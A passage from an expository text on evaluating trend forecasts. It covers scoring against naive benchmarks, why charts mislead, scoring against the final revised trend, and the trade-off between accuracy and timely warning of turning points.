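The last term is the same for every method, so on average, ranking methods by forecast error also ranks them by their distance from the true future trend, which nobody observes. The noise makes the comparison less precise, which is another reason to use many origins.

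Small revisions don't guarantee accurate forecasts either. Zuo and colleagues tested a wavelet method whose past values never change when new data arrive. Its skill score for forecasts one month ahead was 51 percent below ARIMA's. Feng and colleagues point out that improving other indirect measures, such as how exactly the components add up to the original series, does not necessarily improve the forecasts.

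The forecaster should compute the error at the horizon that matters and compare it with the error of a simple method, such as repeating the last value or, for seasonal data, the value from the same point in the previous season. Charts are a poor substitute for this comparison. Hewamalage and colleagues show that a forecast that repeats the latest value of a random walk seems to follow the data closely on a chart, because viewers notice the short horizontal gap between the lines rather than the vertical gap, which is the error.

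Closeness to the two-sided trend is the right score when the user needs the final trend value. A central bank may want to know today what this quarter's output gap will be once later data are in, and an epidemiologist may want to predict the final estimate of this week's infections. The rolling test works as before, except that forecasts can be scored only after most revisions are over, which takes at least two years for quarterly data with $\lambda=1600$. In simulations, where the true trend is known, closeness to that trend is an even better score.

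A forecaster who needs early warning of turns may want a second score for timing. *Forecasting on the Accuracy-Timeliness Frontier* (2026) finds that, in its setting, the forecast with the smallest squared error moves with the current value of the series instead of ahead of it, and that a longer horizon hardly changes this. One of its two proposed methods fixes how strongly the forecast may correlate with the present value, then maximises the forecast's correlation with the value $h$ steps ahead. This gives earlier signals but makes the forecast somewhat less accurate, so the forecaster has to decide how much accuracy to give up for an earlier warning.
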